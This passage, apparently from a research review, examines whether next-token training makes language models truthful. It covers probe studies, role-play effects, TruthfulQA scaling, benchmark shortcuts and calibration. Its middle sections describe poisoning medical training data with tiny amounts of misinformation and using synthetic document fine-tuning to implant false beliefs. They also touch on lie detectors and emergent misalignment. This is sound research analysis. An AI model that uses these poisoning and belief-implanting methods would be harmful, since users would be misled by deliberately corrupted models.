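However, the researchers chose at random which interpretation to label "true", and both were about equally easy to compute. If they had swapped the labels after training, the same network would have counted as untruthful for G and truthful for D. The experiment therefore shows that networks can sort authors into groups and extend a group's habits to new subjects, but being right about the world gives a group no advantage in it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that true answers might be simpler to model in real text, that real authors aren't labeled by name, and that truthful people don't agree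 on everything. They also found that the network's internal state encoded both the true and the false answer, whichever agent was speaking.

The training data contained no text about G and the fourth operator, so the loss did not constrain the models' answers there. The experiment is therefore evidence about how transformers generalize rather than about how a perfect minimizer of the loss would behave.

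### Misinformation in medical training text

Researchers have also planted falsehoods in realistic text. Alber and colleagues (2025) added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a model's training data, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* reports the percentage as a share of training tokens and notes that data sets are too large for experts to screen by hand.

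So little text can have a measurable effect because a predictor matches how often a statement appears in its context, not in the training text as a whole. Suppose text about vaccines makes up 0.01% of a training set, and misinformation about vaccines equal to 0.001% of the set is added. About one token in eleven on that subject is then part of a falsehood. A perfect predictor would repeat the misinformation about that often when asked about vaccines, and hardly ever otherwise. Its average loss and its scores on general tests would barely change. One would therefore expect this result from a good predictor of contaminated text, even if the model had no special weakness.

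Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's statements with a database of known biomedical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. Unlike log loss, the filter uses medical information that doesn't depend on how often people write something.

### Documents that assert a false fact

Other researchers start with a trained model and train it further on invented documents. In this method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, one language model writes thousands of articles, papers and textbook passages as if a false claim were true, and another model trains on them by ordinary text prediction. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it in *Believe It or Not* to test how thoroughly a model adopts a false claim.

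They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta assistant with 70 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as Krestnikov's biggest network. For each of 24 false claims, they trained a copy of the model on 40,000 invented documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some claims described plausible recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others were subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most blatant, such as gravity following an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law, contradicted basic knowledge.

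The models treated most of the claims as true, even in tasks that didn't mention the claims. For example, a model trained on documents in which bakers bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F would use the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven. Telling the models that their training had included something false, and that they should answer from first principles, lowered their agreement with the claims only slightly. They also mostly continued to assert the claims over four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Letting a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference.

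The models were much less consistent about the blatant falsehoods. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly reports that the method works for some claims and fails for others, especially implausible ones. Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which claims training would instill from the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question. This probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures.

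Every invented document that mentions the claim supports it, so a perfect predictor of those documents would repeat the inverse cube law as readily as the news about Indonesia. The observed difference between the two comes from the model's earlier training. That training included a lot of physics that depends on the inverse square law, and fine-tuning on a single claim leaves most of what the model learned from it intact. This favors truth over a blatant falsehood, but only because the earlier text was mostly right about gravity. A model trained on false physics would presumably be just as hard to correct.

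The order of training matters too. The 40,000 documents amount to 20 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the text Llama had already learned from. A perfect predictor of all that text combined would still give 350 °F as the usual temperature in nearly every context, because nearly all writers do. The fine-tuned model gives 450 °F because it saw the false documents last, alongside few documents that contradicted them. So the experiments show that text prediction can implant a falsehood in a large model, but they don't measure how such a model balances true and false text when it learns from both at the same time.

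Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents. The effect was substantially stronger when the documents were more consistent with the invented world and supported the claim more directly, but making them more realistic mattered much less. This resembles the contrast between consistent and random errors in Krestnikov's small models, though here the less consistent documents also gave the claim weaker support. The effect usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and blatant falsehoods needed more. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well for plausible claims. But for one blatant claim, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 while keeping the amount of training the same reduced the model's agreement from 80% to 50%.

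Attributing the claims to well-known institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody made no difference. Under the persona view, one might expect a model to learn more from sources that are usually right. But this was a weak test of that view, because the reputable and disreputable sources all made the same claim. A model can lower its loss by distinguishing reliable authors from unreliable ones only when knowing the author helps it predict the text.

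## Evidence that predicting text teaches a model to tell true from false

Knowing who wrote a text, or whether its statements are true, can help a model predict the rest of it. Suppose a web page claims that the moon landing was a hoax. If people who write this are more likely than others to write that the Earth is flat, a model can lower its log loss by recognizing that the first claim is false and raising the probability it assigns to the second. Log loss can therefore reward a model for keeping track of what is true, even though it doesn't reward the model for asserting it.

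This argument assumes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They wanted to explain a finding from several groups that had trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). A single probe could separate true statements from false ones on many subjects, although nobody had labeled any statements as true or false when training the models.

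### The loss that a model saves

Ravfogel's group used artificial text in which each example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and that subject's attribute. "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British" would be a true example. Every subject has one correct attribute. A hidden variable, set once per example, determines whether the text is true. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise the program picks both at random from the list of all attributes.

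Suppose ρ is 90%, there are 512 attributes, and a model has memorized all the correct ones. If it ignores the first pair when predicting the last token, its best forecast gives the correct attribute a probability of about 90% and spreads the other 10% over the whole list. A model that checks the first pair can do better, because the last attribute is almost certainly correct if the first one is, and random if the first one is wrong. In the random case, the best forecast gives every attribute a probability of 1/512.

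Checking the first pair saves 0.15 bits on true examples. (A bit is the unit of log loss when the logarithm has base 2, and equals 0.69 nats.) It saves 3.3 bits on false ones, where the other model has put most of its probability on an attribute that rarely comes next. The average saving is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.3, or about 0.47 bits. As the list of attributes grows, the saving approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

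H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ).

This is largest, at one bit, when half of the text is true. At 99% true it is only 0.08 bits.

The model that ignores the first pair assigns the correct attribute a probability of about 90%, whatever came before. The model that checks the first pair assigns it nearly 100% after a true pair and 0.2% after a false one, which also averages about 90%. Checking therefore lowers the loss without making the model state the truth more often. The model concentrates its false statements in contexts that already contain one, using its ability to detect falsehood to continue false text more accurately.

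### Memorizing first, tracking truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on this kind of text. In most of their experiments, the model had one layer and 99% of the examples were true. The model memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches, and then gave the correct attribute a probability close to 100% in both true and false examples. A probe became able to tell true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and the change was sudden. At about the same time, the probability of the correct attribute in false examples began to fall.

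For several thousand batches the model gave the true answer even after a falsehood, but further training on the same objective removed this behavior, much as Millidge suggested could happen. The change came later in training when a larger share of the text was true. It still came when 99.9% of the text was true, but not when all of it was, because the change would not then have lowered the loss.

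Ravfogel's group traced the computation in a simplified version of the network. The network retrieves the attribute it has stored for the first subject and subtracts the attribute it has just read. If the two match, they cancel, leaving a vector (a list of numbers) with a smaller magnitude. Normalization then rescales every vector to the same magnitude. This enlarges what remains of a small vector, including the prediction for the second subject, so the model becomes more confident in the fact it has memorized. If the attributes differ, they don't cancel, so the vector is larger and the model spreads probability more evenly across its predictions.

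The researchers also trained transformers with two to nine layers on pairs of short English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts. They made the sentences in each pair either both true or both false. The transformers again memorized first and learned to separate true from false later.

### False context in pretrained models

To test whether a model trained on ordinary text behaves similarly, Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B sentences about which language somebody speaks. They measured the probability the model gave to a sentence's correct final word when other such sentences came before it. This probability was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones, equivalent to a fall from 60% to 13%.

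The researchers then shifted the model's activations in one layer away from the average for false statements and toward the average for true ones. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. The correct answer could therefore still be recovered from the model, and the activations that a probe reads have some influence on what the model writes.

The test does not show why Llama responds to false context. It may have learned from the web that false statements tend to appear together. But language models pick up many kinds of patterns from a prompt, and a model could continue a list of wrong answers without any general notion of truth.

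EleutherAI released copies of Pythia-6.9B saved throughout training, so researchers can track the change as the model learns. Ravfogel and colleagues gave each copy groups of four factual statements in which the first three were all true or all false. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token correctly completed the last statement, how much more uncertain its prediction was (measured by entropy) after false context than after true context, and how well a probe could tell the two contexts apart. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true context above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

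| Training step | Correct completions | Extra entropy after false context | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

The two phases overlap here, perhaps because training on web text keeps introducing new facts. Still, as Pythia became a better predictor, it responded more strongly to falsehoods in its prompt, and this effect kept growing after the gains in recall had slowed. Extra uncertainty leaves more probability for wrong answers, though it isn't the same as asserting something false. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalization produces the separation in Pythia, so larger models may distinguish true from false by some other mechanism.

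### Do false statements cluster in real text?

The argument depends on falsehoods clustering in the text that models learn from. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence of this in *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a data set that labels events mentioned in documents by whether they happened. They kept 71,274 mentions with a "certain" label, of which 2.09% were "certain-false". The chance that two mentions from the same document were both certain-false was 0.0009, about twice what it would be if the labels were independent. They concluded that false assertions tend to appear in the same articles.

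But Li and colleagues apply the negative label to events that, according to the text, certainly did not or will not happen, rather than to false assertions. In one of their examples, a driver braked but was "unable to stop in time". The stopping gets the negative label, although the sentence may be accurate. Li and colleagues also told annotators to ignore knowledge from outside the text, so the annotators could not mark a claim as untrue.

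The documents are also poorly suited to finding falsehoods. They are Wikipedia pages, as Wang, Wang and colleagues explain in their description of the original collection, *MAVEN* (2020), although Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles. An article about a canceled tournament or a failed attack will naturally mention several things that did not happen. One labeling rule may add to this clustering, because it passes the negative label from an event to the events that were preconditions for it.

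Even if the measured clustering is real, it is weak. When one mention in a document is certain-false, the chance that another mention in that document is certain-false rises from about 2% to about 4%. Knowing one label would reduce a predictor's loss on the other by roughly 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.15 bits if the two labels always matched, as they do in the artificial text. A long document contains many such clues, so the total reduction could be larger.

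The mathematical result still holds, because it describes only what a model gains if falsehoods cluster. But it has lost its only direct measurement of real text. It is still plausible that falsehoods cluster, because some websites specialize in conspiracy theories and others employ fact-checkers. A proper test would take claims that somebody has checked against the world and count how often false ones appear in the same document.

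### Reading truthfulness before the answer

A model could also predict better by working out what type of author it is imitating. Joshi and colleagues tested this idea, the persona hypothesis, with their arithmetic agents. They also used questions from TruthfulQA to look for evidence of it in Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions.

The best probe predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, before Alpaca gave it, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts both kinds of error) of about 65%. Probes did no better than guessing on the instruction before the question, which was the same every time, and improved as Alpaca processed more of the question. They also beat guessing in five of the six largest question categories, so the subject alone can't explain the result.

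The probe ran before Alpaca answered, so there was no answer for it to evaluate. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it probably detects the question's style or a false assumption in it. A question that takes a superstition for granted resembles text by people who believe it, and a good predictor would use that resemblance. This supports the idea that models infer a type of author, but it is weak evidence that Alpaca distinguishes true answers from false ones, because a probe could succeed by detecting questions that invite mistakes.

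Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca further on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. The questions are factually unrelated, so learning that blood type does not influence personality, for example, gives a model no information about climate. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic grader | TruthfulQA, human graders | Other misconceptions, human graders |
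|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| General questions (TriviaQA) | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| General questions (MS MARCO) | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Practice at answering questions did not help, as the last two rows show. Training on a quarter as many truthful examples worked about as well, and the improvement carried over to categories the researchers had left out of the training, such as conspiracies and superstitions. This would be expected if the training selected a way of answering that Alpaca could already produce. The same amount of training on false answers had the opposite effect.

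However, some of this improvement could come from regularities in TruthfulQA. Many of its questions contain a false assumption, so a model could score better just by learning to answer "no" more often, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. On 83 questions from a different collection of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score by only 5 points, within the margin of error of about 10 points, while untruthful training lowered it by 23 points. The evidence that a model can generalize untruthfulness to unrelated subjects is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can generalize truthfulness.

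### When a probe and the output disagree

Probes often identify the right answer when a model's own output is wrong. Some researchers took this to mean that models "know" the truth and state something else. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this interpretation on two base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They took each model's choice between two answers to be the one it gave the higher probability, and trained a linear probe to choose between the same two answers from the model's activations.

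The probe was more accurate than the model's own probabilities in every case, but the margin varied widely. With GPT-J, the probe scored 62.5% against 61.8% on general yes-or-no questions, and 88.6% against 84.1% on science questions. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, the probe scored 71.0%, while the model's own probabilities scored 50.4%, about the same as guessing.

Liu and colleagues then sorted the disagreements by how confident each method was. They used "deception" only for cases in which the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, and said that the word implied no intent. Such cases were rare except on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. More often, the output was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure, which they called confabulation. In other cases, one method was unsure and the other was right. Averaging the two methods beat the probe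 alone in four of six tests, so the output contained some information that the probe had missed.

Much of the probe's advantage came from calibration. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had trained the probe on answers labeled as correct or incorrect, whereas the models had learned only to predict text. When they trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output became 6.9 points more accurate than the probe on the science questions and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, although the probe was still 1.7 points more accurate on the general questions. A different prompt might also have narrowed the gap. These results suggest that base models contain information about correctness that their text probabilities don't fully reflect, as one would expect if those probabilities are forecasts of what people write. They give little support to the idea that a model clearly represents the right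 answer but outputs something else.

Later studies found that models do contain information about what is true, but that it is hard to read reliably. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), Orgad and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one, but that truthfulness signals carry over poorly from one data set to another.

### What happens to the probe during role-play

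Having a model imitate an unreliable author is a way to test whether a probe detects truth or agreement with the author. The probe's output for a given statement should stay the same across authors if it detects truth, and change with the author's opinion if it detects agreement.

Adopting a persona can change which claims a model represents as true, depending on the subject. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained probes to classify uncontroversial statements drawn from Wikipedia articles as true or false, then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal or conservative. The probes remained accurate on ordinary facts, except for one type, whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. The personas had a larger effect on contested claims that liberals tend to endorse, on topics such as climate change and election integrity. For these,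 the main probe's median probability of "true" was 86% without a persona, 98% with the liberal persona, and well below 50% with the conservative one.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a conversation can reverse a probe's ratings. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a conversation in which a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. Afterward, a probe for factual answers rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 78% to zero, while on general facts it fell only from 99% to 95%. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the probe's ratings switched back and forth with the speaker. A science-fiction story had much less effect.

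The reversal was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one. Lampinen and colleagues connect this to the fact that larger models adapt better to their context. If they are right, this is another case in which a more capable model follows false text more closely. However, they tested only a few conversations, and questions about a model's consciousness have no agreed answer.

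Other role-play barely changes the probes' scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and scored statements that people of the time believed but that are now known to be false. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. After training on 300 answers in character, the model identified itself as the figure 98% of the time, but the scores of these old beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. This suggests that they started at about 0.38, well above the average for false statements. They may have started high because the probe partly reflects how often people have asserted a statement, or because the subjects are less familiar than the simple facts used to train the probe.

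The same researchers found a much larger shift, of 0.28, for false statements about historical atrocities in a model with emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behavior that results from training on a narrow set of harmful examples. Training can therefore change what a model says without changing how it represents the claim, but some training changes both.

The results may be mixed because different probes measure different things. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected answers from three models playing 15 characters who deny established facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They placed the true answer and the character's false one after the same instruction to play the character, so a probe could not succeed by recognizing the instruction. Many of the eight probes they took from earlier work failed.

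To find out why, they built tests in which the false answer followed a formatting instruction, agreed with a character's private belief, or was the more probable continuation. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. The failure on probable continuations is especially relevant here because a probe that tracks probability only measures the model's forecast of the text. Its success would not show that the model had learned anything about truth beyond that forecast.

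von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with their instructions. It passed all three tests and separated true answers from the characters' false ones better than the others did. So a model's activations can contain the answer it would normally give while it writes the opposite. But the models in these role-play studies had all been through post-training, which teaches a model to answer as an honest assistant. The probe may have found that assistant's answer, and a base model has no assistant to fall back on.

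### Truth, majority opinion or a type of author

In Ravfogel's artificial network, "true" means the attribute that most often follows a subject, so the network can succeed without any access to truth. If nearly all of the text called Churchill French, the network would treat "British" as false and become less confident after reading it. A probe that detects agreement with the majority will seem to detect truth on capitals and birthplaces, where most writers are right, but it will classify a popular myth as true.

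Experiments that change the training text support the same conclusion. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth probe to Qwen3-32B and applied it, unchanged, to copies of the model fine-tuned on text about different imagined worlds. The probe still separated ordinary true statements from false ones. But it also scored claims from the world each copy had learned about above their negations, and claims from worlds that the copy's text contradicted below their negations, in all 12 cases that could be tested. The model's internal signal therefore followed what its latest training text asserted.

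Majority opinion can't be the whole explanation, however. It would not change when a model starts to play a conservative or a mystic, and a probe could not use it to predict how truthful an answer will be before the model writes it. The type of author explains these results better. It also explains how training on a few true answers could make a model reject unrelated myths, because the training shifts the model toward authors who reject myths in general. It explains less well why the probes stay accurate on ordinary facts during most role-play, unless even a mystic usually agrees that Paris is the capital of France.

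The two explanations are compatible. A good predictor has to compare a statement with what people usually write to recognize an unusual author, and it has to identify the author to predict the next statement. Ravfogel's network uses a single variable for both.

A stronger claim is that models represent truth itself, in a way that could let them correct errors made by the people who wrote their training text. This could happen where different kinds of evidence bear on a statement, as in the problems to which Krestnikov added verification steps. To test this, researchers would need false claims that nearly all writers accept but that other facts in the training text contradict. The probing experiments instead use truths that many people have written down, so a probe can succeed by finding the answer that reliable authors give.

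## Tests of pretrained models on misconceptions and on confidence

TruthfulQA (Lin et al., 2021) consists of questions that many people get wrong, whereas most probing experiments use facts that nearly everyone gets right. TruthfulQA therefore tests more directly whether a model trained on ordinary web text repeats the writers' errors.

### How the researchers chose the questions

TruthfulQA has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wrote them all, aiming for questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. They tested the first batch on the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They sampled several answers to each question and dropped the questions the model consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, without testing those on the model first.

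Each GPT model's prompt contained five ordinary questions with correct answers, a nonsense question answered with "I have no comment" as an example of how to abstain, and then the test question. The models answered by greedy decoding. The researchers graded the answers themselves, without knowing which model had written them. For comparison, one person answered 250 of the questions, with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each.

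The table gives results for two families of base models: GPT-3 and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and GPT-J. The last column gives the average truth score, from 0 to 1, on the 380 questions that the researchers had not tried on GPT-3.

| Model | True answers | True and informative answers | Truth score, untried questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 14.2% | 0.378 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 0.316 |
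| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 0.258 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 0.284 |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 43.6% | 10.3% | 0.384 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 37.9% | 16.2% | 0.382 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 40.0% | 21.9% | 0.370 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.8% | 18.2% | 0.287 |
| Person | 94% | 87% | – |

The largest model in each family gave the fewest true answers, but it gave more answers that were both true and informative than the smallest did. The smallest GPT-3 gave true but uninformative answers to 22.8% of the questions, while the largest did so for only 2.2%. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest answered, "You smash a mirror." The whole decline in truthfulness therefore came from the loss of uninformative answers, and false answers replaced most of them.

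A predictor approaching the data distribution should behave roughly this way, since a model can't repeat the superstition about mirrors until it has learned what people say about them. But the result doesn't mean that the larger models knew fewer truths. The human score is also the wrong target for a perfect predictor, because it measures what a careful person can find out with a search engine, not how often web writers state the truth after a similar opening. Nobody has measured that frequency for these questions.

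### Imitation or ignorance?

Lin and colleagues' choice of questions could have produced some of the decline. Keeping the questions that one model gets wrong makes that model look worse than related models, even if it is no less truthful in general. From 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters, GPT-3's average truth score fell from 0.236 to 0.209 over all the questions, but rose from 0.258 to 0.284 on the untried ones. These figures imply a fall from about 0.22 to 0.14 on the 437 selected questions. The last step of GPT-3's decline therefore seems to be due to selection, but the earlier steps also appear on the untried questions, so selection does not seem to explain them.

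GPT-J provides better evidence, because the researchers had not used its answers to select the questions, and it was still much less truthful than the smaller models in its family. Its training text and abilities resembled GPT-3's, so falsehoods learned from the text should appear in both models. A flaw peculiar to GPT-3, such as trouble with an unusual sentence structure, would be less likely to appear in GPT-J.

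Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. For example, GPT-3 gave China as the origin of fortune cookies, which is false, but correctly gave the United States as the origin of chocolate chip cookies. Truthfulness on the edited questions rose with model size in every family, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-J did well. This suggests that the form of the original questions did not cause the errors.

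Rewording the questions without changing their meaning made little difference to the scores. GPT-3 gave three seconds as the answer to both "How long is a goldfish's memory?" and "How long does a goldfish remember something?" Scores also still fell with model size when the researchers sampled answers at random instead of using greedy decoding.

These checks make ignorance and odd wording poor explanations for most of the errors. The checks are still indirect, because Lin and colleagues did not count how often each false answer appears in the training text. They also acknowledge that a weakness related to the meaning of the questions, rather than their form, would be harder to rule out.

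### What happened in later base models

Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, some of which improved with size. These results came from a multiple-choice version of the test, which scores a model by the probabilities it gives to prepared answers. Among the largest versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model with up to 280 billion parameters, scores rose with size. Gopher's developers had filtered its training text more heavily for high-quality, scientific sources. Anthropic's models also improved at large sizes, but only after extra training to behave as if they had been given a prompt encouraging honesty. Without that training, their scores fell with size, as GPT-3's had.

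Evans, Chua and Lin (January 2025) wrote in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the scores of recent base models seemed to improve with size, but they were unsure whether this was also true when models wrote their own answers. Base models still scored substantially lower than chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that much of the chat models' truthfulness comes from post-training.

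Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, collected public multiple-choice scores for 63 base models from 16 families. Amin reports that in most families trained on ordinary web text, the TruthfulQA score falls and then rises as models grow. The turning point ranges from about 0.12 billion parameters in Meta's OPT family to 7 billion in the Falcon family. Families trained on more carefully selected text, such as Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen3, improved at every size tested.

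The turning points are uncertain. For the Pythia family, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 billion to 13.4 billion parameters, beyond the size of the largest Pythia model. The OLMo family's TruthfulQA score was 31.1% at both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, while its score on a test of commonsense reasoning rose by 13.9 points. Amin treats this as independent confirmation, but two equal scores can't show that a curve turns between them. Despite the paper's title, the scores measure which answers a model favors, not whether it lies.

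Still, several sources report that newer base models do better as their size increases. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), accuracy on TruthfulQA rose with size in every model family tested. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, scored 22.4%, below the 26% expected from guessing. This suggests that it favored the false answers, since a model that had learned nothing relevant should score about 26%.

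Truthfulness can fall and then rise as models grow without contradicting the proof about log loss, because the proof describes only a perfect predictor, not the imperfect models that come before it. A small model can learn a popular phrase such as "seven years of bad luck" before it learns which writers use it. A larger model may infer from six correct trivia answers in its prompt that the author is careful, and continue as a careful author would. Web text that follows such a prompt could be truthful much more often than web text on average.

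The training text, which developers now filter more carefully, could also explain the rise. Amin's comparison of model families gives this some support, but Amin concedes that the developers of Qwen3 changed other parts of the training too. It is hard to tell these explanations apart without a series of models that differ only in size, trained on the same text and scored on answers they write themselves.

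### Shortcuts and leaked questions

Multiple-choice scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to truthfulness. In the original format, several wrong options often said the same thing in different words. If two options both say that Walt Disney's body is frozen, neither can be the only correct answer. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that simple rules of this kind could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without the question. (TurnTrout is the username of the researcher Alex Turner.)

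Evans, Chua and Lin responded with a version that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer. They found that nearly all models did better on it than on the old version. If models had been using the extra options as clues, the strong ones should have done better on the old version, so such clues probably didn't inflate past scores.

The new version also has shortcuts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the correct answer from the pair without seeing the question. It chose correctly on 83% of pairs it had not seen in training. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, reached 68.9% accuracy using six surface features, such as the number of negations and the length of the answer. According to the paper's web page, 25% of the true answers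 open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

A question about a myth often calls for the answer "no", so this imbalance is partly natural. And the success of a classifier trained to find shortcuts doesn't prove that ordinary models use them. But a change in training that made a model favor cautious or negative answers would raise its score even if the model had learned nothing about the myths. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the imbalance, which left 476 pairs in which the six features can barely distinguish the true answer from the false one. Having a base model write its own answer avoids the problem.

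Leaked test questions are harder to deal with. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) lists TruthfulQA among the tests reported as contaminated, with GPT-3.5 as the affected model. Leaks are common for other tests too. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one large training corpus for exact matches to a sample of questions from the knowledge test MMLU and found 27.7% of them, usually with the answers.

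Once many web pages contain TruthfulQA's questions followed by its reference answers, a perfect predictor that recognizes a question will continue with the reference answer. It could still repeat the misconception behind the question in a conversation that doesn't resemble the test. A high score from a base model trained on recent web text is therefore weaker evidence of general truthfulness than the same score would have been in 2021.

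### Measuring confidence by repeated sampling

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat errors that people make. Other tests measure whether a base model's uncertainty matches its chance of being wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one can read this uncertainty from the model's next-token probabilities. This doesn't work for free-form answers, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning.

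Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question 50 times at a temperature of 1 and grouping the answers by meaning. For arithmetic, a program compares the final numbers, and for other questions, a second language model groups the answers. Confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers are Paris, the confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with 70% confidence, the most common answer is right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level.

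More than 650 experiments tested open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and from Google, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four data sets contained mathematics, one at grade-school level and one mostly at competition level. The other two were TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after reasoning step by step.

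Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Size made little difference to calibration, and some models with fewer than a billion parameters were very well calibrated even though they answered far fewer questions correctly than larger models did.

### Why low log loss predicts calibration

Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to its favored answer on some set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of the favored answer by 0.64, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, lowers the model's confidence to 60%. By the calculation used earlier for rescaling, this reduces the expected log loss by 0.023 nats per question. An underconfident model can reduce its loss in the same way by raising its confidence.

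Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, which is a much weaker assumption than that the model has reached the lowest possible loss. Their assumption is similar to the argument that the miscalibration term is small in the theorems about singletons.

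A model that writes one token at a time can make the adjustment only if it can predict its own answer. When it begins a sentence with "The capital", it must estimate how likely the sentence is to end in "Paris" so that it can raise or lower that probability. It does not need to determine whether Paris is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment if the network had these estimates, but they do not prove that training will produce such an addition.

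To test this part of the argument, they trained a small add-on for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. The add-on had to predict the distribution of the model's final answers to a grade-school math problem from the problem alone. The models were well calibrated in the settings where the add-on succeeded and poorly calibrated where it failed, which was mostly when the models reasoned step by step.

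Calibration also depends on when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often continue past that point because accuracy is still improving, and some of their networks become severely overconfident. A language model trained until it nearly minimized loss on its training set would presumably lose its calibration too.

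A model can be calibrated without being close to the data distribution. If nearly all writers give the right answer to a trivia question, a perfect predictor would give that answer a probability of nearly 100%. A small model that gives it 30%, and is right on 30% of such questions, is calibrated but far from the optimum. The calibration result shows that base models' probabilities reflect what they have failed to learn.

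The results also depend on the questions, because log loss rewards agreement with the text and the four data sets cover subjects on which the text is mostly right. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test TruthfulQA, but they note that their theory does not cover its questions and that models could well be miscalibrated on them. On such questions, a model's confidence in an answer can match how often the text gives that answer without matching how likely it is to be true.

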